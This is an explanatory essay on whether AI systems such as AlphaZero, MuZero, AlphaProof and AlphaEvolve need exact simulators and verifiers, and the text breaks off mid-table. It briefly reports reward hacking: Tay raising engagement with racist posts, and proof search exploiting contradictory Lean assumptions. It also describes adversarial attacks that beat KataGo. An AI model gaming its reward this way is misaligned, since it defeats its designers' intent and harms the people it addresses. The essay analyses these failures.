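# The dependence of search-plus-learning systems on perfect simulators and automatic verifiers

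## The systems and the argument

Search-plus-learning systems combine a trained neural network, which proposes and rates options, with a search procedure that tries many of them. Some of the best-known results in artificial intelligence come from such systems, including chess play stronger than any person's and the discovery of new mathematics. Nearly all of those results come from settings with exact rules or an exact way of checking answers. Sceptics infer that the approach works only in such settings, and that it cannot plan a war, run a company or change a voter's mind.

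Most of this debate concerns four systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and learned to beat a champion program at each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaProof, whose method Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind (2024) put at silver-medal level. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses a language model to rewrite short functions. One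 of those functions produced a new 512-point cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, rewrites whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

### The loop they share

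Each system repeats the same steps. A network proposes an attempt, and a program tests and scores it. The system then keeps the good attempts to build on, or adjusts the network to make better proposals.

In AlphaZero an attempt is a move. Given a board position, the network outputs a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value estimate (a prediction of the final result). The search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore further. When a game ends, the rules give a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then shifts the value estimate towards that result and the policy towards the moves that the search favoured. AlphaZero plays both sides of these games, a method called self-play, so it has a well-matched opponent at every stage.

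AlphaEvolve's attempts are computer programs. The user writes a function called `evaluate` that takes a solution and returns one or more scores. A language model receives earlier programs with their scores and suggests changes, evaluators run the changed program, and a database stores it for use in later requests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection in a population of programs. The language model stays the same while the stock of programs improves. AlphaZero and AlphaProof change the network itself by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which each update makes the actions that earned a higher reward more probable. The reward is the number that training or search tries to raise.

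The debate concerns two components. A simulator is a program that returns the situation following any action and that its users can reset and rerun at will. An automatic verifier is a program that scores or accepts a finished attempt without human judgment. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game serve as both. Silver and colleagues state that the search uses them to work out the position after a sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. AlphaEvolve often needs only a verifier. When the task is to find a large graph with some property, the `evaluate` function checks the property and returns the graph's size, and no program has to predict what happens next.

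In chess, designers can reward exactly what they want, which is winning. Outside games and mathematics, they often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something close to it that they can measure. A system that raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted is reward hacking. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave an example in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. According to Domingos, Tay maximised engagement by posting racist insults. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

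### The argument and its two forms

Set out as premises, the sceptical argument runs:

1. AlphaZero, AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed exact rules or an exact score to succeed.
2. Strategy, persuasion and most of the work people do have neither.
3. So the successes do not carry over to strategy, persuasion and most work.

The makers of these systems concede much of this. Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation protects AlphaEvolve from the language model's wrong suggestions, but that it also puts tasks requiring manual experiments out of scope. On the second premise, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators.

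Still, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also requires a premise about whether anything else can replace the exact rules or the exact score, and versions of the argument differ on this point. The strong form holds that nothing can. On this view, a search without a trustworthy score cannot tell good attempts from bad ones, more computing power only produces more unsorted attempts, and the limit is one of principle. The weak form holds that substitutes can work but take extra time and money and introduce errors. A single clear success with an inexact substitute would refute the strong form. Assessing the weak form requires estimating the size of these drawbacks, which could be small for one task and prohibitive for another.

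Even in mathematics, having a verifier in principle doesn't remove the work of writing a good one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months of significant effort discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system towards valid solutions.

Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria*, which help customers judge whether a problem suits AlphaEvolve, are looser than the first premise suggests. They allow scores from exact calculation, but also estimates from held-out test data, results from specialised simulation tools and load tests on real equipment. They specify an evaluation that typically takes a few minutes, and they describe fast, automated and deterministic loops as critical. This is a vendor's guidance and doesn't prove that the looser scores work well, but it suggests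 that "exact" is too strong a word for what the method requires, and that speed and automation may matter as much as exactness.

### Who holds which version

The argument is nearly as old as AlphaZero. In Quanta Magazine's 2018 article, Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas "generalize readily" and called games very unusual. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the results so far came from worlds that a computer could simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, stressed the large difference between a true model of an environment and one estimated from data. Noam Brown, then at Carnegie Mellon, said the neglected difficulty was hidden information, although his own program had already beaten professionals at poker, where players hide their cards. By contrast, Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, expected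 self-play to grow in importance and suggested that it might help train dialogue systems. These were mostly hedged hunches about a young method. They mixed the complaint that the world is hard to simulate with the complaint that its goals are hard to write down as a number, and the two are better considered separately.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, developed the complaint about simulation at length in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He was answering a reader who had argued that the real world, like chess, follows simple rules, those of physics, so a system could train in simulation and then act in the real world. Lee grants that this works for some tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill transferred well enough, with caveats. The simulator does not have to be perfect for such tasks, as long as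 the skills learned in it still work in the real world.

Lee's doubts about simulators concern people and missing facts. Waymo, the self-driving car company, reported in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following directions from police officers. Simulating an officer directing traffic requires simulating the officer's mind. An invasion of Taiwan would be even harder to simulate, because the planner would need to know where the defenders' troops are, whether they have secret weapons, how good morale is and what the American public will tolerate, and no army can run practice invasions to collect the data. Rockets can have unforeseen faults, and engineers who overlook a fault in the design will probably leave it out of the simulator too. Landing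 a simulated rocket is therefore a different and probably easier problem than landing a real one, whereas a chess program plays the real game. Lee concludes that for many problems a simulator can't replace gathering real-world data, because building the simulator requires that data.

Lee disputes only that self-play in a simulated world can make a system far better than humans, and he expects AI to help with war games and rocket design. His examples also apply to human experts, who cannot practice invasions either. A system without good feedback on strategy could still match or beat human strategists, though it would have to learn by some method other than AlphaZero's.

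The complaint about scores has its best-known statement in a blog post by the AI researcher Jason Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes many trials to fill in and a moment to check. A new diet, by contrast, takes a sentence to propose and years to test. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five criteria:

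1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the check tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond passing or failing them.

A company's decision to enter a new market falls short on nearly all of these criteria. The result comes only once, years later, and is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

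Wei's law belongs to the weak form, because it implies only that training AI gets harder as a task gets harder to check. Its boldest prediction is that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, which leaves open whether AI will solve hard-to-verify tasks. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, as when someone writes an answer key for a maths contest or tests for a coding problem. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far and that most of them are easy to verify. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei himself points out, benchmarks that fail the first four criteria struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks that could show whether AI fails or succeeds on them.

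Continuous reward, at least, seems more helpful than necessary. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope in December 2023, because it was unclear how to score proofs richly enough. AlphaProof, a different system trained to prove theorems, reached medal standard at the task the following July, so another design could get around the problem.

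In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reduces the requirements to three. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can reward each attempt. He expects progress on tasks that meet these requirements, which may surpass top experts, and his examples include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. Creative and strategic tasks lag by comparison. He thinks tasks with no check have to rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or on the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

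By the following spring, Karpathy's position was clearly the weak form. In a talk he published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he said that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, though some tasks are easier than others. Even for writing, he said, one could imagine a council of language models acting as judges. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an independent account of the talk, takes him to mean that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

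In the same talk, Karpathy adds that performance also depends on what the laboratories choose to train on. He attributes much of the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large quantity of chess data added to the training set. He also reports that leading models may advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away because it is close, a mistake that is trivial to check. So AI may lag at a task because nobody trained it there, and the lag alone does not show that the task is hard to verify.

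### Verifiers in use and verifiers in training

In all of these versions, saying that a task "has" a verifier can describe two situations, which *Rethinking Verifiability* separates. In the first, the problem that someone wants solved comes with its own check. In AlphaEvolve, for example, the verifier is available while the system is in use, so the search can continue until the score stops rising. Wei remarks that the training problem and the test problem are the same here, so "overfitting", normally a fault, does no harm.

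In the other situation, the check exists only during training. The standard case is contest mathematics, where trainers use an answer key to reward a language model for reaching the right answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a user later brings a new problem, there is no key. The model must generalise from the problems it trained on, and nothing outside it catches its mistakes.

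AlphaZero and AlphaProof rely on checks both in training and in use. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of chess during a match just as it does in training, and AlphaProof's finished proof still has to pass the checker. Both systems therefore offer little evidence about how a skill holds up without the check. The skill does not transfer even between board games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The method carried over because each new game had its own exact rules.

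Search can also use weak or partial checks. *Rethinking Verifiability* describes a model that receives only written instructions for a program, writes its own tests from them, and searches for code that passes. The tests may be wrong, so they are a weak check, but better than none. A large problem that nobody can check as a whole may also break into parts that have reliable checks, and a system could run an AlphaEvolve-style search on each of those parts.

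Whether a system needs a verifier only in training matters for strategy and persuasion, because such a system could train on cases with known results and then give advice in a case whose result is unknown. The sceptical argument is strongest against systems that also need a verifier when they are used. For the others, it depends on how far their skills generalise.

Choosing between the strong form and the weak form therefore comes down to questions that experiments can address:

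- How exact did the rules and the scores have to be in the four systems, and what happened when they were slightly wrong?
- Can a model learned from data, whether of human opponents, of a physical scene or of a robot's surroundings, take the place of exact rules?
- Does a network trained on human judgments, or a language model asked to grade, still track quality once a search pushes hard against it?
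- Do measured results in the world, such as a click, a purchase or a donation, arrive quickly and cleanly enough to learn from, and do they stand for what the designers wanted?
- How well do AI systems do at strategy and forecasting, compared with people who also get little feedback?
- Do skills that a model acquires on checkable tasks appear in work that nobody can check automatically?

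## Exact rules in AlphaZero and learned rules in MuZero

AlphaZero uses the exact rules of each game in several parts of its algorithm. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, uses them in only some of those parts, so comparing the two programs shows where exact rules mattered.

### One move

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain, which early in a game is far from checkmate. The network outputs a policy and a value estimate for that position, and the search includes the value estimate in the running average of every move on the path.

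At each position on the way down, the search prefers moves with a high average value so far, a high probability in the policy and few visits. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version of this rule that MuZero uses. Slightly simplified, each move gets the score

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value on a scale from 0 to 1, P is its probability in the policy, n is the number of visits to this move and N is the number of visits to all the moves at that position. Suppose that after 100 simulations a favourite has 80 visits, an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.5, while a rival has 20 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. The favourite scores about 0.63 and the rival about 0.68, so the next simulation explores the rival even though its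 results so far are worse. If those results stay worse, the rival's bonus shrinks with each visit and the search goes back to the favourite.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations to choose each move. At the start of each search, it adds some noise to the policy so that unusual moves get tried. The search produces π, the share of visits that each move received, and AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to π. In matches, it plays the most visited move.

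AlphaZero uses the rules at every step down the search tree, both to compute the new position and to exclude illegal moves. The network's chess policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, so the program sets the probabilities of the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. When a line reaches checkmate or a draw, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

Everywhere else the search relies on estimates, which contain errors. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging all the estimates below a move tends to cancel those errors, whereas older chess programs, which assume best play by both sides, pass the largest error up to the top of the tree. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the champion program Stockfish. It won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72.

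### One training step

Each position from a finished game becomes a training example with two targets: the visit shares π from the search at that position, and the final result z of the game. The network's own outputs for the position are the policy p and the value estimate v. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the result, and −π·log p is smallest when the policy matches the visit shares. The term c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small, which is a standard way to avoid fitting the examples too closely.

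For example, suppose a position has three legal moves and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. If the network had estimated v = 0.2, the value term is 0.64. If the search had split its visits 70%, 20% and 10% among the moves and the policy had given them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the policy term is about 0.99. It would fall to about 0.80 if the policy matched the search exactly. Training therefore pushes the policy to produce in one step the move probabilities that the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better policy.

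A strong network learns to choose many of the moves that search would choose, so it keeps much of what the simulator contributes during training even when the simulator is not running. KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains by self-play, like AlphaZero. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), KataGo's policy alone picked the same move as a search of 400 simulations in 74.0% of test positions, taken from the middle of games between strong amateurs. The amateurs' moves matched the search 39.5% of the time. Some of the policy's disagreements with the search are probably between moves of nearly equal value.

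The rules also shape the training data. They determine the format in which the network outputs moves and what it receives as input, such as castling rights, the number of times a position has occurred and the number of moves without progress. Of the two targets in the loss, only the game result z comes directly from the rules. Even so, AlphaZero's training did not follow the rules of chess exactly, because it counted games that ran past a maximum length as draws. The quality of the other target, the visit shares π, depends on the quality of the search, which uses the network's own estimates.

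### What cheap repetition bought

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, running 800 simulations in 40 milliseconds for each move. Silver and colleagues do not report the average length of a game. Assuming 80 moves, counting both players, the total is about 2.8 trillion simulations. This assumption is consistent with the hardware, since 3.5 billion moves at 40 milliseconds each would keep about 4,300 chips busy for nine hours, and the team used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games.

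The same number of games, played one after another at one a minute, would take about 84 years. Playing on 5,000 boards at once would cut that to six days, but few tasks outside a computer can be run in 5,000 identical copies.

Even 84 years of real games would supply only the moves that the players made. For each of those moves, AlphaZero also tried about 800 continuations and took them back. Real experience cannot supply this hypothetical play at any speed, because a general or a sales team cannot take back a move to see how another would have gone. MuZero replaced the exact rules used in this hypothetical play with learned ones.

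### Learned rules inside the search

MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the current observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third computes a policy and a value estimate from any hidden state. MuZero can run a tree search much like AlphaZero's without consulting the rules, because it applies the dynamics function wherever AlphaZero would compute the next position.

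Training starts from a position in a finished game. The network applies the dynamics function five times, using the next five moves from that game. At each step, training compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with the game's result, and the predicted reward with the actual reward. Board games drop the reward term because their only reward is the result. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board. It only has to hold what helps predict the policy, value and reward, which is much easier than predicting everything on the screen.

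| Where the rules could enter | AlphaZero | MuZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position after a move inside the search | Exact rules | Dynamics function |
| Legal moves in the current position | Exact rules | Exact rules |
| Legal moves deeper in the search | Exact rules | Learned policy, with no check |
| End of the game inside the search | Exact rules stop and score the line | No stop; the value estimate carries on |
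| Next position and result in training games | Exact rules | Exact rules |

MuZero's search can do without checks for illegal moves and finished games. Training games contain no illegal moves, and the policy soon gives almost no probability to moves that never occur. Training also teaches the network to keep predicting the same result for positions after the end of a game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn the search's hidden states back into pictures. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the search tree contained impossible positions, including a stone on an occupied point and moves made after one side had already won. These positions did little harm because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

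MuZero still trains by playing the real game because its training targets come from that play. The game supplies the legal moves at the root of each search, the position that follows each chosen move and the result. If MuZero generated its training games from its own predictions, nothing would correct a wrong prediction.

MuZero's design also retained some human knowledge of the rules. The chess version of MuZero receives the last 100 positions, compared with eight for AlphaZero, so that it can predict draws correctly.

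### How far the learned model held up

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation per position. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained Go programs more search time. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, and its dynamics function had been trained to predict only five moves ahead. In searches up to a hundred times longer, MuZero still kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the exact rules.

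For the simulator inside the search, MuZero's Go result refutes the strong form of the sceptical argument.

The gains from search were smaller on the 57 Atari video games, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations a move. Its average score rose until searches reached about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped slightly in much longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. Another likely reason is that these games need less planning. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy.

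The experiments by Guei and colleagues support the first explanation and help explain the Go result. The pictures decoded from the model's predictions became blurrier the further ahead it predicted, a familiar problem with learned world models, and they deteriorated faster in Atari than in board games. In 9 × 9 Go, single value estimates also got worse with depth, but averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong the errors were all in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them, but they stayed within a narrow range. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The networks in this study were far smaller than DeepMind's and trained with 16 or 18 simulations a move, so the point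 at which more search starts to hurt play may differ in full-size systems.

Averaging cancels a model's errors only if they go both ways. If the model consistently overrates one kind of plan, a longer search finds more plans of that kind and averaging preserves the mistake. A model of an election or a battle could easily err this way, for instance by always underrating the other side's response.

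MuZero's results also come from exact environments. An Atari emulator is a perfect simulator, and MuZero acted in it without being able to rewind it. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A more sample-efficient version, which revisits old games with the latest network to compute fresh training targets, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731%, against 2,041% for the full version, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester.

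MuZero depended on rewards as much as on its model. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where the human testers averaged about 4,750 and 6,460 points. Both games rarely award points, and a search that almost never finds a reward has little to guide it, however good its model. The 2019 version also did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and it assumed that each action has only one possible outcome, though later versions handle chance.

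Timothy B. Lee's objection therefore still partly applies to MuZero. A system can learn its own simulator and plan with it at a superhuman level, but the learning took millions of games, or years of play, in environments that always gave the correct next state and score.

### Exact rules and beatable play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) addressed the opposite question, whether exact rules are enough, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Like any Go player, it could only place stones or pass.

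The team's early attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered the game into a position where KataGo passed too soon, then passed too, ending the game with the attacker ahead on points. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules. After a simple patch stopped KataGo from passing early, it beat this attacker in all 1,000 test games.

The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. With 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of 1,000 games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations a move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which takes over an hour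 a move on good home hardware. The attacker is nonetheless a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. The rules gave its search the exact position after every move it examined, but the policy and the value estimate decide which moves it examines, and both were badly wrong about rings of stones. Exact rules correct the estimate for a position only if the search or the training games reach it. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but far too slowly to be a practical defence.

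Humans can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. People have since used the same method against several other strong Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

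Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences, and a newly trained attacker beat each of them:

- **More practice on ring positions.** KataGo's own training kept adding examples. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the project, an attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, and another attacker then won 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network.
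- **Repeated attack and defence.** The team alternated nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with 26% of the defender's computing power.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this caused the trouble with large rings. The team trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits.

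Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. In one quite different attack, KataGo gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

Because the weakness persisted with a different network, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may never learn to judge positions that such an opponent would not create. If so, the weakness came from the games used for training, not from the exact simulator. Training against a population of varied opponents might help, as might methods from games with hidden information.

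Despite these results, KataGo remains far superior to people playing ordinary Go, and the attackers needed either heavy computing with access to its network or a trick that someone had already found. But an opponent in war, business or politics would look for such tricks, and even in a game whose rules are known exactly, each patch worked only until somebody trained a new attacker. The researchers see a possible solution, because defending against any one known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way of generating attacks might let a program train against enough of them to resist new ones too.

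## Automatic verifiers in AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematical proof. It uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in its own formal language, in place of the rules of chess. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use simpler verifiers, which are short programs written for each problem that run an attempt and return a number. Lean very rarely accepts an invalid proof, but somebody has to translate the problem into its language correctly. A scoring program doesn't need that translation, but it may contain mistakes, and a search that tries thousands of attempts is likely to find them.

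### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

A proof in Lean starts from the statement to prove, called the goal. The prover, human or machine, enters a command called a tactic, which might apply a known theorem, simplify a formula or split the goal into cases. Lean returns whatever still needs proving, or an error if the tactic does not apply, and the proof is finished when nothing is left. Like the rules of chess, Lean computes the situation after each step, which makes it a simulator, and recognises a finished proof, which makes it an automatic verifier.

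One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues printed solves problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad. Four numbers satisfy a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof did this with two tactics. The first applied the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means from Lean's library, which here implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second called an automatic procedure for inequalities, which finished the proof using a few hints from AlphaProof, such as the cubes of a − b and b − c.

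Finding even two such steps is hard because a tactic can contain any formula, so nobody can list the options in advance, as they could the few dozen legal moves in a chess position. AlphaProof's network is a language model with 3 billion parameters that writes tactics as text. The search samples six tactics at a position, can draw more later, and chooses among them with a formula much like AlphaZero's. A chess player needs only one good move per turn, but when a tactic splits a goal into cases, the proof has to settle every case, so the search has a separate rule for these positions.

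AlphaZero started from random play, but a prover that started from random text would almost never finish a proof and earn a reward, much as MuZero scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. The team therefore first trained the network on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Each example pairs a position in a human proof with the tactic that came next. Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of the training data came from these examples.

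### Eighty million exercises

A chess program can train by playing itself, but a prover needs statements to prove, and people have written few of them in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the team collected about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language and adapted a Gemini language model to translate them into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the resulting training set had 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each original problem.

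With that many automatic translations, a good number are presumably wrong. This matters little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check either attempt. During training, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement half the time.

A component called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof attempts. It gives a weight of 1 to statements labelled "interesting", 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to those fully proved and 0 to those disproved, so AlphaProof rarely returns to easy statements and never to ones it has refuted. A first attempt gets 250 simulations, and each failure raises the budget by 17% up to a cap of 16,000, which takes 27 failures. When Lean accepts a proof, the network trains on its steps and becomes more likely to propose similar ones. The store of recent training examples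 held 60 million pairs of position and tactic, 200 times the number of human-written pairs.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats this process on a single problem. It generates millions of variants, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on the successes until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It presumably helps because some variants are easier than the original and their proofs contain steps that the original also needs. Lean checks every attempted proof, so nobody has to know the answer to any variant. The method therefore needs a verifier while it works on a new problem, as well as during training.

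### Three days for a silver medal

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. The geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules and awarded 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

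Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Hubert and colleagues measured how the results on past Olympiad problems depend on computing time. In the table below, a TPU-minute is one minute of computing on one of Google's specialised chips, and the two larger budgets include test-time reinforcement learning.

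| Computing budget per problem | Algebra solved | Number theory solved | Combinatorics solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest. It raised solve rates a lot in algebra and number theory but only a little in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). Both problems the system failed to solve at the 2024 contest were also in combinatorics. Lean checks combinatorics proofs as exactly as any others, so an exact verifier is not enough to make a problem tractable. Lean confirms a finished proof, but until then the search depends on the network's own tactics and value estimates to identify promising steps. Combinatorics may also be harder to express in Lean, or less well covered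 by its library, and these solve rates are not enough to separate the explanations.

### What Lean certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies the statement as written in Lean, which may differ, sometimes subtly, from what the person who wrote it intended.

A problem from the 2000 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, illustrates a Lean convention that can make a formal statement differ from the intended one. Positive numbers x₀, x₁, x₂, … add up to A, and the question is which values the sum of their squares can take. (The answer is any number strictly between 0 and A².) Lean gives every infinite sum a value, which is 0 if the sum does not converge. AlphaProof's proof uses this convention near the start to conclude that the sum converges, because A is not 0. The convention is harmless here, but it causes trouble if someone formalizes the claim that the squares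 of infinitely many positive numbers have a positive sum and forgets to require convergence. For the sequence 1, 1, 1, … Lean's sum is 0, so the formal statement is false even though the intended one is sensible.

Mistakes in the other direction are worse because they make a hard problem trivial. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a whole number to be both even and odd, then any conclusion follows from them and Lean will accept a proof of it. A search rewarded for accepted proofs is therefore rewarded for exploiting the contradiction.

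A bad translation does little harm in training, but it would have ruined a solution in the contest, where people translated the six problems by hand. No program can fully check a translation, because the original problem is in ordinary language. The formal statement is therefore a proxy for the intended one, and the proof is only as good as the match between them. The formal statement is usually short, so a reader who doubts the result can check a few lines and ignore the proof. This helps because AlphaProof's proofs are close to unreadable; the one for the Putnam problem, for example, uses the word "and" as a name for a number.

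Contest problems also often ask for an answer, which the formal statement has to contain before anyone can prove it. A reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread started by AlphaProof developer Eric Wieser, quotes the team's explanation that four of the six problems asked for an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generated hundreds of candidates by writing and running code, and the right one was among them each time. A wrong candidate gives a false statement, so Lean will never accept a proof of it. Nearly all the guesses can therefore be wrong as long as one is right.

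In the same thread, another reader copied one of the printed proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error, because a tactic had changed since AlphaProof used it. Wieser replied with directions to the exact version the team had used, so the certificate is valid only with that version of the software.

By the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind had switched to a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without translation into Lean. The model reached gold-medal standard.

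### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both start with a few simple programs, each of which produces a candidate solution, and then repeatedly rewrite, score and store programs. Only some of the better-scoring programs go back to the language model as material for new versions.

A mathematician looking for a large graph with no triangles could search directly through graphs, starting with a random one and adding or removing one edge at a time, but such searches tend to get stuck at messy graphs that no single change improves. Many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, whereas messy ones often don't. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* suggests that a search over programs therefore leans towards simple, structured solutions. The following table condenses a comparison of the two systems that the paper reproduces.

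| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
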